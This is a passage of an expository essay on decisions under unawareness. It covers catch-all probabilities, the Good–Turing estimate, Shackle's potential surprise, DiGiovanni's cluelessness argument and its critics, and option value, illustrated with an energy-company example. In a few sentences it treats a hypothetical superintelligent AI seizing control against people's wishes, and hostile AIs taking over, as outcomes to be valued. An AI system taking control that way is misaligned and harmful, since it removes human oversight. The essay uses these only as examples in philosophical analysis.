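2. The sorceress Kirke (Circe) tells Odysseus that sailors who hear the Sirens stay and die. "Go near" now leads to a further choice between sailing on and tarrying, and no sailor has ever had the willpower to sail on.
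3. Kirke suggests that the crew stop everyone's ears with wax, which lets them pass the island safely.
4. She then suggests that the crew tie Odysseus to the mast with his ears open, so that he can hear the song and survive.

Suppose that arriving early is worth 100, arriving late 70, dying −1,000, and hearing the Sirens and getting home 120. In the first tree, going near the island is best because 100 is more than 70. In the second, avoiding it is best. In the third and fourth, going near it is best again, for 100 and then for 120. Odysseus is adding new states and options to his lists, not learning which of the states already listed is true.

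Most theories of unawareness assume a universal state space, large enough to contain every model the agent might later use. Hammond rejects this assumption because an analyst would have to know everything in advance to write the space down. He thinks it unreasonable to suppose that such an analyst exists even for chess, whose fixed rules everyone knows. He sees the same difficulty in a finished tree that already includes every branch that will later be added.

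His criticism is only partly fair to Karni and Vierø, whose nine states do not require an all-knowing analyst. Their list is complete only because *x* covers whatever they leave out. But *x* stands for new consequences, whereas wax and rope gave Odysseus new options. Karni and Vierø leave anticipating new options to future work, so their theory could represent a sailor's fear of the island but not his hope that someone will think of a way past it.

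When Hammond's agent cannot model a branch of her decision tree, she cuts it off and puts a number in its place. This number, which Hammond calls a subjective evaluation, is the agent's estimate of the expected utility she would have calculated for the branch if she had been able to analyse it in full. She then works backwards from the ends of the tree, averaging the values of the branches that follow each chance event, taking the highest value at each choice, and using her estimate at each cut.

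A sailor who has never heard of Sirens could use this method. Suppose he has noticed that ships taking the short route seldom come home. He cuts the tree after "go near" and values that branch at 20 instead of 100. He then takes the long route, which he values at 70, without any idea of what is on the island. If he has reason to expect good advice on the way, he should give the branch a higher value.

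For the energy company, a cut on the branch that follows "build the plant" gives the same arithmetic as the catch-all. The tree adds a reminder that the company will still have choices to make after the surprise. It might sell the plant, convert it or start renting out generators, and its evaluation should allow for these responses even though it cannot list them. (This is also why it can pay to wait before making a choice that is hard to reverse.)

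After each decision, the agent discards the branches she can no longer reach, adds detail to the rest and chooses again. Hammond illustrates the danger of failing to add detail with a 2006 chess game in which the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, overlooked that the program Deep Fritz could checkmate him in one move. Kramnik said he had first worked out the losing sequence five moves earlier and had rechecked it after every move. Hammond thinks Kramnik became so attached to the plan that he failed to revise his model of the game.

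Chess programs also show how an agent can sometimes obtain good evaluations. In Monte Carlo tree search, the program plays out many games from a position, choosing moves partly at random, and uses the average result as the position's value. The method works because every simulated game follows the actual rules. If a company's present model doesn't include generators, its simulations of the next 20 years will never produce one, however many it runs. Hammond grants that evaluations, like utilities, need a justification that his theory does not supply. He suggests that the evaluations may be improved by scenario planning, in which people work through a few detailed stories about the future.

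### Estimating the chance of something new

The company still needs a value for *e*. It cannot estimate the probability of a generator it has never thought of, but it can count how often something new has happened before. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2022) develops this idea. In its model, an agent observes one object in each period. She cannot name the objects beforehand, but she can refer to them by when they first appear, so she can consider events such as "the third object will be new" or "the third object will be the same as the first".

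Schipper assumes that each observation comes about in the same way, so that the order of the results does not matter. Seeing one kind of object twice and then a new one should be as likely as seeing one kind and then a second kind twice. He also assumes that the chance of something new depends only on the number of periods so far, T, and the number of different kinds seen so far, k. The agent must not rule out any pattern in advance, and her chance of seeing a known kind again may depend only on T and on how often she has seen that kind. Under these assumptions,

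P(the next object is new) = (αk + θ) / (T + θ)

where θ (theta) reflects how strongly she expected novelty at the start, and α (alpha), which is at least 0 and less than 1, reflects how far past novelties lead her to expect more.

Schipper compares this to drawing balls from an urn. The urn starts with only a black ball, which stands for novelty and has weight θ. When the agent draws a coloured ball, she returns it with another of the same colour. When she draws a black ball, she returns it with another black ball of weight α and a ball of a new colour of weight 1 − α.

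Suppose the company uses its records to identify the development that most changed demand for its power in each of the past 20 years, and finds six kinds, such as cold winters, recessions and new factories. Setting θ to 1 and α to 0 gives a rule that goes back to the nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan. Under this rule, the chance of a new kind next year is 1/21, or 4.8 per cent. If α is 0.5 instead, the chance is 4/21, or 19 per cent.

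Even the lower figure is serious for a plant that will run for 20 years. Under De Morgan's rule, the chance that nothing new appears in that time is 20/21 × 21/22 × … × 39/40, which equals one half. If *e* is 50 per cent, the company should prefer the lease if a new development would favour the lease by more than 10 on average. But many new developments will be harmless to the plant, and the rule does not distinguish them from the ruinous ones.

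The result also depends heavily on α and θ. Schipper shows how to work them out from the agent's bets. In the simpler version, where α is 0, suppose she values money in proportion to its amount and would pay 50 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the second object differs from the first. Her θ is then 1. An experimenter can use this procedure to learn what she already believes, but she can't use it to work out what she ought to believe.

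The Good–Turing estimate avoids these parameters. It estimates the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds that have not yet appeared, and *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to the work of Alan Turing and Irving J. Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. The estimate is

missing mass ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

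This is reasonable because the observations whose kind appears only once are exactly those that would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The fraction of such observations is therefore a natural estimate of how often the next one will be new.

Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answers the same question 15 times. Its answers fall into six groups of 8, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Three groups contain only one answer, so the estimate is 3/15, or 20 per cent, against a true value of 21 per cent. If three of the energy company's six kinds of development occurred only once in 20 years, its estimate for next year would be 3/20, or 15 per cent.

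The estimate is fragile with so few observations. If one of the three rare developments had happened a second time, in place of one of the common ones, the company's figure would have been 10 per cent instead of 15. Vipulanandan and colleagues propose a correction that moves the estimate towards 50 per cent when it depends heavily on things seen once. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case average squared error at about 0.61 divided by the number of observations. That corresponds to a typical error of about 17 percentage points for 20 observations, which is larger than the company's estimate, and about 2.5 points for 1,000.

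More observations may not help an agent who is worried about very small probabilities. An error of one percentage point matters little if the true chance is 15 per cent, but it makes the estimate useless if the true chance is one in a million. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2015) proves that no method can guarantee a small error relative to the true value without some assumption about how the probabilities are distributed. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) describes one assumption that is enough for the Good–Turing estimate to achieve this. Roughly, the assumption is that the probabilities of rarer and rarer kinds fall slowly and regularly, so that there are always many rare kinds left to find.

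These results all apply to independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. A naturalist catching butterflies in one forest comes close to meeting these conditions, but the energy company does not, because one invention often leads to others and the pace of invention can change. The company's count is still somewhat useful, because it shows that new kinds of developments have been fairly common. It would be a poor guide if a new technology had just made further inventions much easier.

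### Valuing the unforeseen by what it resembles

An agent cannot tell from a count of past surprises how bad the next one will be for each option. The easiest assumption is that all options would be equally good if something unforeseen happened. Then *d* is zero and the agent can leave out the catch-all. Bordley (1993) notes in *A Bayesian Variant of Shafer's Commonalities for Modelling Unforeseen Events* that analysts commonly do this, but considers it often wrong because an unforeseen event may closely resemble a foreseen one in the respects that matter.

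In this method, the agent describes events by a few characteristics and ranks these by how much they affect the value of her options. She treats an unforeseen event as similar to the foreseen events that match it on the most important characteristics. To value an option under the unforeseen event, she takes the option's average value across those similar events. Beforehand, she needs only the probability that an unforeseen event resembling, say, low demand will occur.

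For the energy company, the most important characteristic is probably how much power people buy from it. An event in which they buy less resembles low demand, where the plant is worth 50 and the lease 80, so *d* is 30. The lease is better only if *e* exceeds 25 per cent. Bordley points out that the method in effect raises the probabilities of foreseen events. If the company gives a probability of 0.1 to unforeseen events like low demand, it should treat the probability of low demand as 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.28. The plant is then worth 0.72 × 100 + 0.28 × 50 = 86, and the company builds it.

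With the generator's true values, a probability of 0.1 would have been more than enough to make the lease better. Like de Blanc's translation between models, the method fails here because it averages old values, and the company had foreseen nothing worse than 50. For unforeseen events that resemble nothing on the list, Bordley returns to the assumption that all options are equally good, so these events don't affect the decision. Yet they may well do the most harm to an agent who has built everything around the old model. The method is therefore best suited to mild surprises. A company that wants to allow for severe ones could add past disasters in other industries, such as the collapse of film sales when people bought digital cameras, to its list of foreseen events.

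### Shackle's objection

The economist Shackle thought that even careful analysis could not produce a defensible probability for the catch-all, which he called the residual hypothesis. *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone* (Derbyshire, 2026) defends this view. Kaplan and Garrick discussed the same problem in risk analysis in 1981. They imagined a critic who would never trust a list of scenarios because it might leave out ones nobody had thought of. They suggested adding a category for all other scenarios, but acknowledged that its probability was an open question.

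Shackle's first reason was that important decisions are often unique. They change the circumstances in which people make them, so nobody can repeat them and count the results. For example, if the company builds a large plant and raises its prices to pay for it, it may encourage somebody to invent the generator. His second reason was that probabilities must add up to one, which causes trouble when the list of possibilities grows. If the residual is too small, new possibilities will take probability from the old ones, including some that deserve attention.

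People seem likely to give the residual too little probability. Derbyshire describes a bias in which people judge a broad category less probable than the sum of its parts. Someone might put the chance of being late tomorrow at 10 per cent, then give oversleeping, heavy traffic and meeting a friend on the way chances that add up to more than that. Nobody can break "something else" into parts, so its probability is especially likely to be too low.

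Derbyshire also uses an example by Feduzi and Runde, in which a woman estimates the proportion of red balls in an urn that she believes contains only red and black ones. She draws a yellow ball, and she cannot use Bayes' rule to decide what to do next. An agent who follows Schipper's rule can carry on after the yellow ball, because the rule gives "a new colour" a probability from the start. Shackle's point about unique decisions is harder to answer, because Schipper's rule requires a series of similar observations.

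Shackle wanted to replace probability with *potential surprise*. The agent asks how surprised she would be if something happened, given how she sees the world now. The scale might run from 0, for something that nothing seems to prevent, to 10, for something she thinks impossible. The numbers do not need to add up to a fixed total. The company could give both high and low demand a 0. If it then thought of the generator and gave it a 3, the other two would stay at 0. To choose, the agent looks at each option's most striking good outcome and most striking bad outcome, considering their value and how surprising they would be.

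This solves the problem of adding up, but it discards some of the company's best information, because high and low demand both get a 0 although one is four times as probable as the other. The company also still has to decide how surprised it would be by something it has not thought of, and how good or bad that thing would be. An outcome without a description is unlikely to attract anyone's attention, so the residual may have no effect on the choice.

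Shackle's objection is strongest against an agent who claims to know *e* precisely, and the company may not need a precise value. If it is confident that *e* is at least 10 per cent and that *d* is at least 100, it should take the lease, because the break-even point for a *d* of 100 is 9.1 per cent. If it can say only that *e* is between 1 and 50 per cent, the same *d* does not determine whether it should take the lease. Some philosophers go further than Shackle and argue that an agent in this position cannot justify any particular value for the catch-all.

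## Whether unawareness can leave no option better than another

If the energy company cannot justify any particular value for the catch-all, it may also be unable to justify preferring either the plant or the lease to the other. In *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance*, a 2025 essay series, Anthony DiGiovanni argues that impartial altruists are always in this position. Impartial altruists try to do what is best for everyone, and they count all the consequences of an act, however distant in space or time.

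Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, had already argued that the indirect effects of our actions are overwhelmingly important and inscrutable. He thought this was hard to reconcile with many priorities of effective altruists, who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can. DiGiovanni adds that many of these effects have never occurred to us.

The EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, invited critics to respond and published a selection of their essays in August 2026 during its *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). According to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026), the competition drew 76 essays. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, who has written with DiGiovanni. They gave prizes to three essays but withheld a larger one of up to $50,000, and their minds had "not been significantly changed". Given who the judges were, this outcome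 is weak evidence that the argument is sound.

### The argument

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, restates the argument as three premises:

- Normative: to justify preferring option A to option B on impartial grounds, we need a reason to expect that an idealized version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
- Conceptual: if our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no reason to expect the idealized self to rank A higher, to rank B higher or to rank them equally.
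- Empirical: because of unawareness, our understanding is that coarse for every pair of options.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring any option to any other on impartial grounds. The options include doing nothing, which also has distant consequences.

### Intervals in place of single numbers

DiGiovanni argues against precise expected values on the grounds that they would be arbitrary. Suppose someone wants to value a future in which a superintelligent AI takes over against people's wishes. This description covers many different worlds. In one, the AI turns everything it can reach into paperclips, and in another it leaves people 1 per cent of what it can reach. DiGiovanni (2025) uses these two worlds in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* to show how an imprecise value arises. One reasonable set of weights gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and another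 gives them 0.2 and 0.8. If the paperclip world were worth 0 and the other 10, the expected value would be 2 with the first set of weights and 8 with the second.

He therefore calculates an option's expected value under every probability distribution that the evidence allows, and keeps the whole set of results. He doesn't think more thought would reveal one of them to be the true value. He admits that the ends of the range are somewhat arbitrary too, but considers a range the least bad way to represent such vague beliefs.

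To compare two options, he uses a version of the maximality rule. Option A is better than option B if and only if A has the higher expected value under every distribution in the set. If neither option is better and their expected values differ under at least one distribution, they are incomparable.

To illustrate the rule, suppose the energy company somehow knew how the generator would affect each option, so that the plant was worth 90 − 190*e* and the lease 80 − 20*e*, where *e* is the probability of something unforeseen. The table shows how the options compare if the company knows only a range for *e*.

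| Range for *e* | Value of the plant | Value of the lease | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 per cent | 52 to 88.1 | 76 to 79.8 | Incomparable |
| 6 to 20 per cent | 52 to 78.6 | 76 to 78.8 | The lease is better |

The intervals overlap in both rows, so overlap alone does not make options incomparable. When *e* is at least 6 per cent, the lease is better at every possible value, though by only 0.2 at the lower end. When *e* can be as low as 1 per cent, the plant is better at some values and the lease at others.

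Incomparable options differ from equally good ones. If the plant and the lease were equally good, a rebate worth 1 on the lease would make the lease better. In the first row, the options remain incomparable even with the rebate, because the plant would still be ahead by more than 7 when *e* is 1 per cent.

### Why the intervals might be too wide

DiGiovanni gives several reasons for thinking that the ranges are too wide to rank any options. Suppose someone campaigns for the welfare of digital minds and then realizes that the campaign could help hostile AIs take over by making people sympathize with them. She should probably become more pessimistic about the catch-all, the possibilities she has still not thought of, but it is unclear by how much. Another reason is that the ideas that occur to her are a biased sample. People who like to act may think mostly of reasons for acting, and everyone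 is influenced by what they read and whom they talk to.

Another reason is that the possibilities she has thought of are vague. She could divide the future into finer categories, but their number grows exponentially with the number of features she considers. Ten yes-or-no questions produce 1,024 categories, and each would still contain very different worlds.

DiGiovanni also points out that altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of a project. West (2026) gives an example in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*. Someone campaigns against eating beef to reduce the suffering of farm animals, then realizes that people who give up beef will partly switch to eating smaller animals. Producing the same amount of food from smaller animals takes more days of life on factory farms.

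In a worked example, DiGiovanni considers research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have the wrong goals. But the research could also speed up AI development or make companies complacent. He estimates that it changes the probability of a permanent takeover by AI by between −2 and +1 percentage points, and the probability of lasting rule by benevolent humans by between −0.5 and +1 points. If benevolent rule were worth 100 and every other future 0, the research would be worth between −0.5 and +1. But the values of the other futures are also uncertain, which widens the range.

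He says that he made these figures up, and that this is the point, because nobody has grounds for narrower ones. But the conclusion depends entirely on the ranges including both positive and negative values, and a critic can ask for grounds for that too. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think that any reasonable set of probabilities would still favour work on AI risk. They doubt that such a set would include any distribution on which this work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni replies that they underestimate how easily the work could backfire.

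### The case for precise numbers

Greaves and MacAskill also deny that unawareness poses a special problem for precise expected values. They argue that an agent facing ordinary uncertainty lacks information too, but still weighs the possibilities against one another. DiGiovanni replies that under ordinary uncertainty the agent can at least specify the outcomes she is weighing, which she cannot do under unawareness.

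Other critics argue that people who use precise probabilities make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question, because anyone who measures which decisions are better on average must already have decided how much weight to give each kind of case. His answer is less convincing when people can check the results, as a forecaster can by comparing her precise forecasts for hundreds of elections with what happened. Some critics take the success of such forecasters as evidence that human guesses about the far future are at least better than chance. DiGiovanni accepts this as weak evidence, but he sees no clear way to weigh it against the biases that affect which ideas occur to us.

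Another objection is that someone with incomparable options can make a series of exchanges that is certain to lose money. In the first row of the table, the company may exchange a lease with a rebate for the plant, since neither is better, and then exchange the plant for a lease without the rebate, for the same reason. It has lost the rebate and gained nothing. DiGiovanni replies that this objection assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that a choice should depend only on what the agent can still reach, not on what she has given up. An agent who rejects this principle can take the rebate into account and refuse the second exchange.

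None of this shows that precise probabilities lead to worse choices. If an agent picks one distribution from the set and takes the option with the highest expected value under it, no other option can be better under every distribution in the set, so DiGiovanni's rule permits her choice. But he denies that she has an impartial reason to use that distribution rather than another.

### Whether the standard of justification is too high

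DiGiovanni's normative premise is less demanding than it may seem. It requires only a reason to think that a rule of thumb leads to better consequences. A driver has such a reason to check her mirrors before changing lanes, because accident records support the habit, even if she has no idea what a perfect driver would calculate. On his view, nothing comparable supports a rule of thumb for improving the whole future.

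Elliott Thornley's essay raises a harder problem for the premise. Suppose an agent has three options and can say only that the probability that some claim is true is between 5 and 95 per cent.

| Option | Value if the claim is true | Value if it is false | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on the claim | 100 | 0 | 5 to 95 |
| Bet against the claim | 0 | 100 | 5 to 95 |
| Take a sure thing | 10 | 10 | 10 |

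Each bet is no better than the sure thing under some probabilities, so by DiGiovanni's standard she is not justified in preferring either bet to the sure thing. Yet under every probability, at least one of the bets is worth 50 or more, so the sure thing is never the best option. It seems odd to say that she has no reason against choosing the sure thing.

Thornley also shows that the conclusion does not follow even if the premises are true. The agent could toss a fair coin to choose between the two bets. This plan is worth 50 whatever the probability of the claim, so it beats the sure thing under every distribution, and she is justified in preferring it. More generally, under standard assumptions, if an option is not the best under any distribution, some random mixture of the other options beats it under all of them.

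Real options of this kind may be common. A gift of exactly $50 to a charity is probably one, because nobody could conclude by reflection alone that it would do more good than both $49 and $51. Thornley recommends avoiding them and choosing an option that is uniquely best under at least one distribution.

Clifton, in his comments as a judge, called this a neat argument but did not change his mind about cluelessness. An option that is best under one distribution can be terrible under another. For instance, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best under one distribution, and leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development might be best under another. Clifton also doubts that the agent must prefer the coin toss, partly because once the coin has landed, she is comparing a single bet with the sure thing, and the two are incomparable again.

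If random mixtures count as options, Thornley's argument refutes the claim that no option is ever better than another. But it gives the agent little guidance, because a great many options may each be best under some distribution.

### Letting one distribution decide

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* (2026) challenges the maximality rule. Suppose a group of people faces lifelong torture. One option does nothing, and the other has effects that range from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing all of it. Under the maximality rule, neither option is better, because the second might add that nanosecond. A tiny piece of evidence that ruled out this possibility would make the second option strictly better. Vinding finds it implausible that such a small change should matter so much when all the earlier evidence in favour of the option made no difference.

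He proposes that one option can be better than another to some degree. One of his possible measures divides the difference between the midpoints of the two intervals by the sum of their half-widths. When the company's *e* ranges from 1 to 20 per cent, the midpoints are 77.9 for the lease and 70.05 for the plant, and the half-widths are 1.9 and 18.05. The lease is therefore better to degree 7.85/19.95, or 0.39. A score above 1 would mean that the intervals did not overlap.

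Clifton pointed out a serious flaw in this measure: adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking. In Vinding's example, the expected values of two options range from −1 to 1 and from −2 to 0, and the addition swaps these ranges. This can happen because the background consequences are good under some distributions and bad under others. Vinding thinks the reversal may be defensible, and his proposal does not rest on this measure alone.

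DiGiovanni has some sympathy with the criticism of the maximality rule, but his main reply is that the ends of the intervals are so vague that he cannot tell whether an option's possible benefits extend further than its possible harms. If he is right, using midpoints will not help to compare the options. Vinding disagrees about the evidence. He thinks the arguments for some strategies, such as building up flexible resources for later altruists, are stronger than the arguments against them. The torture example is still a strong objection to the rule, but replacing the rule would not by itself rank the options.

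### Whether unknown effects cancel out

MacAskill and others respond to the empirical premise by arguing that if we do not know whether an act's unknown effects are good or bad, we should expect the good and bad ones to cancel out, so we can decide by the effects we can foresee. This amounts to the common practice of leaving the catch-all out of the calculation.

DiGiovanni objects that not knowing the direction of the unknown effects does not imply that they balance exactly. When the campaigner for digital minds discovers a way her campaign could backfire, the discovery should affect what she expects of the remaining unknowns, so even if they were balanced before, they no longer are.

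A defender could answer that she should revise her estimate and carry on, since one discovery shows her which way to revise it. DiGiovanni replies that different considerations support revising it in different directions. The discovery may suggest that more bad news is to come, or only that she has lately been looking for bad news. The assumption of balance is most plausible when nothing favours either side, as with whether a short walk will eventually cause or prevent a storm. It is much less plausible when an agent has several reasons on each side and does not know how strong they are.

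### Unawareness as unfinished thinking

The campaigner against beef already knew that people would switch to other meat and that chickens are smaller than cows. West concludes that the campaigner lacked the time to put these facts together. On this view, unawareness is a limit on computation, and an agent can estimate how much her mind is likely to change with further thought.

Let *v* be her present estimate of how much better A is than B. West assumes that the law of iterated expectations holds for her own thinking, so she cannot predict whether more thought will raise or lower this estimate. Let *R* be the expected square of the total change still to come. A standard result, Cantelli's inequality, then gives

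P(further thought reverses the ranking) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²/R)

If *v* is 10 and the typical remaining change, √R, is 5, the chance of a reversal is at most 1/(1 + 4), or 20 per cent. If √R is 20, the limit is 80 per cent, which gives little assurance. West suggests estimating *R* from the size of past revisions. He expects revisions to shrink because people tend to think first of what seems most important to them.

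The chess program Stockfish decides when to stop searching in a similar way. In West's example, its preferred move changes on the 16th round of search, so it continues for longer. It returns to its earlier choice on the 18th round, and stops on the 20th because the choice has stayed the same for three rounds.

Pedro Afonso, commenting on the essay, objected that chess programs have learned from huge numbers of games that resemble the one they are playing, whereas the future may not resemble the past. West replied that the inequality holds for any distribution, but agreed that the estimate of *R* depends on such a resemblance. He also acknowledges that the limit may turn out to be high, and that an agent who has finished thinking may still have poor information.

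The formula requires single numbers for *v* and *R*, and DiGiovanni denies that an impartial altruist can justify them. The formula also covers only what the agent could work out from what she already knows, so it leaves out cases like the energy company's, which could not have deduced the generator from its records. West himself finds the most compelling examples of reversals in facts that people did not know at the time, which his formula also excludes.

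### A simulation of clueless agents

*The Learning Trap* (Pandori, 2026) tests how agents with imprecise beliefs perform. The AI model Claude Fable 5 wrote the whole essay and its code. Dan Pandori chose the line of criticism from several that the model suggested, and he reproduced the results.

In the main simulation, an agent makes 500 choices among ten projects and a safe option worth 0. The simulation draws each project's true value from a bell curve centred on 0, so about half the projects do harm. Whenever the agent tries a project, it receives a noisy report of its value. The essay compares four policies, with averages over 300 runs:

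| Policy | Average total value |
|---|---|
| Hold precise beliefs and usually choose what looks best, with some experimenting | about 661 |
| Hold imprecise beliefs and pick at random among options that no other option beats | about 670 |
| Hold imprecise beliefs and act only if a project looks good under every distribution | 0 |
| Pick a project at random | near 0 |

For comparison, an agent that knew the best project from the start would average about 770. The cautious agent never acted in any run, because its initial beliefs allow every project to be harmful and it learns about a project only by trying it. The agent that picked at random had the same initial beliefs, but its choices produced evidence. At first it could rule out none of the eleven options, and by the end only one remained. Incomparability therefore did very little harm when the agent could see the results of its choices,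 and the cautious agent's loss came from treating incomparability as a reason to do nothing.

In a second model, without feedback, an agent chooses once between two acts with equal and opposite values and has no evidence about which is good. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a precise guess gained an average of 0.001, the same as tossing a coin and indistinguishable from zero. The essay concedes that DiGiovanni is right about cases like this.

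The last model compares two long-term policies. An agent can stay in a familiar field, which yields 1 per period, or try an unfamiliar one. With probability *p*, the new field yields 2 per period. Otherwise the agent suffers a single loss of 50 and goes back. Trying the new field is worthwhile if *p* exceeds a threshold that falls as the number of periods grows:

| Periods | Threshold for *p* |
|---|---|
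| 10 | 84 per cent |
| 50 | 51 per cent |
| 100 | 34 per cent |
| 250 | 17 per cent |
| 500 | 9 per cent |

If the agent can say only that *p* is between 15 and 90 per cent, exploring is better over 500 periods for every value in that range. The essay concludes that policies can be comparable even when single acts are not.

DiGiovanni replied that he had never recommended inaction, since he thinks there is no impartial reason for it either. He added that it is much easier to learn about some new considerations than about all those that could reverse the verdict. Finally, the agent may not know how many periods it has. The table supports this last point, since the same range for *p* would leave the two policies incomparable over 250 periods.

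The essay acknowledges that its models are far simpler than any real altruistic decision. The last model treats awareness growth as the discovery of a single fact, but real agents may encounter things they lack the concepts to recognize. None of the models represents consequences on a cosmic scale, and the essay says that whether our situation resembles the models is a matter of judgment. Pandori and DiGiovanni still disagree about how much people can learn about the distant effects of their actions.

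### How far the argument reaches

DiGiovanni's argument applies only to values that take very distant consequences into account. He does not claim that nothing matters or that every choice is arbitrary. People can still have reasons to be honest or compassionate, or to look after their families.

Ngo objects that people are also unaware of many things when they make everyday decisions, yet nobody concludes that they are clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni answers that options become incomparable only when their ranking depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He trusts an intuitive ranking if people understand well how their actions produce the relevant results and have often succeeded in similar cases. A person choosing lunch meets both conditions, but DiGiovanni thinks nobody trying to improve the whole future meets either.

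Many decisions fall between these extremes. Jim Buhler's entry, *The Train to Arbitraryland* (2026), suggests starting from an idealized case in which pressing a button is certain to cause a catastrophe, then adding realistic complications one by one. This may reveal where a justified preference becomes an arbitrary one, if it ever does. Vinding doubts that the maximality rule can put the boundary in a sensible place. If the set of distributions includes enough strange possibilities, such as our living in a computer simulation, the rule may not even favour ordinary safety precautions.

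The energy company cares about its own earnings over 20 years, so it can ignore most of what troubles DiGiovanni. It understands its plant and has long records of demand. But those records come from a time when households had to buy from a supplier, and the company's past success is poor evidence about a market where they don't have to. Considering only its own earnings narrows the range of possible values, but doesn't guarantee that the company can rank its options. If it can say only that the chance of something like the generator is between 1 and 20 per cent, DiGiovanni's rule leaves the plant and the lease incomparable.

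## Keeping options open

An agent that cannot rank its options may not have to choose between them yet. The energy company might be able to wait a year and find out whether anyone will sell a cheap local generator. It can then take the lease if someone will, or still build the plant if not.

### The value of waiting

Suppose that waiting costs *c* and that the generator has a 5 per cent chance of arriving. Building now is then worth 80.5 and leasing now 79, as before. If the company waits, it will know after a year whether the generator is coming, but not whether demand will be high or low. Waiting is worth

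0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 60 − c = 88.5 − c

Waiting is best if *c* is less than 8, the expected value of a 5 per cent chance of avoiding a loss of 160. That loss is how much worse the plant does than the lease when customers have generators.

Economists call this gain an option value. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that planners who ignore what they may learn later will choose irreversible projects too often. The company would make this mistake if it started building just because 80.5 is more than 79. The size of the mistake depends on how hard the plant is to undo. If the company could sell the plant once the generator arrived, and end up with 40 instead of −100, building now would be worth 87.5, and waiting would be better only if it cost less than 1.

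| Chance of the generator | Build now | Lease now | Wait, before subtracting *c* | Waiting is best if *c* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 88.1 | 79.8 | 89.7 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 80.5 | 79 | 88.5 | 8 |
| 20% | 52 | 76 | 84 | 8 |
| 50% | −5 | 70 | 75 | 5 |

Waiting is worth most, about 9.4, when the chance is 1 in 17, which makes the plant and the lease equally good. Waiting can also help a company that has only a range of probabilities. If the chance is between 1 and 20 per cent, DiGiovanni's rule cannot rank the plant and the lease. But if waiting costs less than 1.6, waiting is better than both at every probability in the range.

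### Waiting for something one cannot describe

A company that has never thought of the generator cannot make this calculation. In its original model, it would still build the plant after waiting a year for news of something other than demand, so waiting is worth 90 − c and building now is worth 90.

Adding a catch-all gives waiting some value, but less than the table suggests. Let *q* be the probability that, if the generator is coming, the company will notice within the year and understand what it means for the plant. If the company notices nothing, it builds and may still be ruined. Waiting is worth 80.5 + 8q − c, so it beats building only if *c* is less than 8q. If *q* is one quarter, the limit falls from 8 to 2. A company that knows it is waiting for a generator can follow patents and the price of small motors, but a company waiting for "something else" doesn't know which developments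 to follow.

It is also unclear when such a company should stop waiting. News about the generator would settle the question, but a year without surprises provides little evidence about surprises in general. Under De Morgan's rule, such a year lowers the chance of a new kind of development next year only from 1/21 to 1/22. If waiting was worthwhile this year, it will probably look worthwhile next year too, and the company may never build anything.

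An agent that delays a decision to resolve a known uncertainty can also get some protection against the unforeseen. If the company could learn in a year whether demand will be high or low, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 80 = 96 under its original model, 6 more than building now. If it waited for this reason, it might also hear about the generator before building anything.

### What a preference for flexibility reveals

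An observer may learn from such choices which possibilities an agent is allowing for. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Suppose a diner must book a restaurant months ahead. If she knew she would want steak, a restaurant that also served salad would be no better than one that served only steak. If she strictly prefers the restaurant with both dishes to a steak-only one and to a salad-only one, she must think she might want either dish.

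Kreps assumed that a larger menu is never worse than a smaller one, and that a dish that adds nothing to a menu would also add nothing to a longer version of it. He proved that a person whose ranking of menus meets these conditions behaves as if she valued each menu *x* at

V(x) = Σ max U(b, s)

where the sum runs over a list of states *s*, and the maximum is the utility of the best item *b* on the menu in that state. Savage's theory starts from a list of states, whereas here the list comes out of the person's choices. Each state is simply a way she might rank the items when the time comes. In these terms, building now is a menu with only the plant on it, and waiting is a menu with both the plant and the lease. If the company pays to wait, an observer can infer that it allows for circumstances in which the lease would be better, but not what they are.

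The list is not unique, however. Suppose a diner cares only about how many of three dishes are on the menu. Either of these lists of moods would explain her choices:

| Dish | Mood 1 | Mood 2 | Mood 3 | Mood A | Mood B | Mood C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fish | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steak | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Salad | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 with the numbered moods and 3, 5 and 6 with the lettered moods, so both lists rank the menus the same way. Combining the lists would also give this ranking, so the number of states is weak evidence of how uncertain she is.

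Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, solved this problem by adding lotteries to the menus. Suppose a menu offers fish or a coin toss between steak and salad, and the restaurant adds a coin toss between fish and steak. The addition raises the menu's value from 4.5 to 5 with the lettered moods but leaves it at 5 with the numbered moods. Whether the diner values the extra coin toss therefore shows which list fits her. Dekel and colleagues proved that the list is essentially unique if her later preferences follow expected utility. Their main condition is that she doesn't care whether she can toss coins to choose between the items on a menu.

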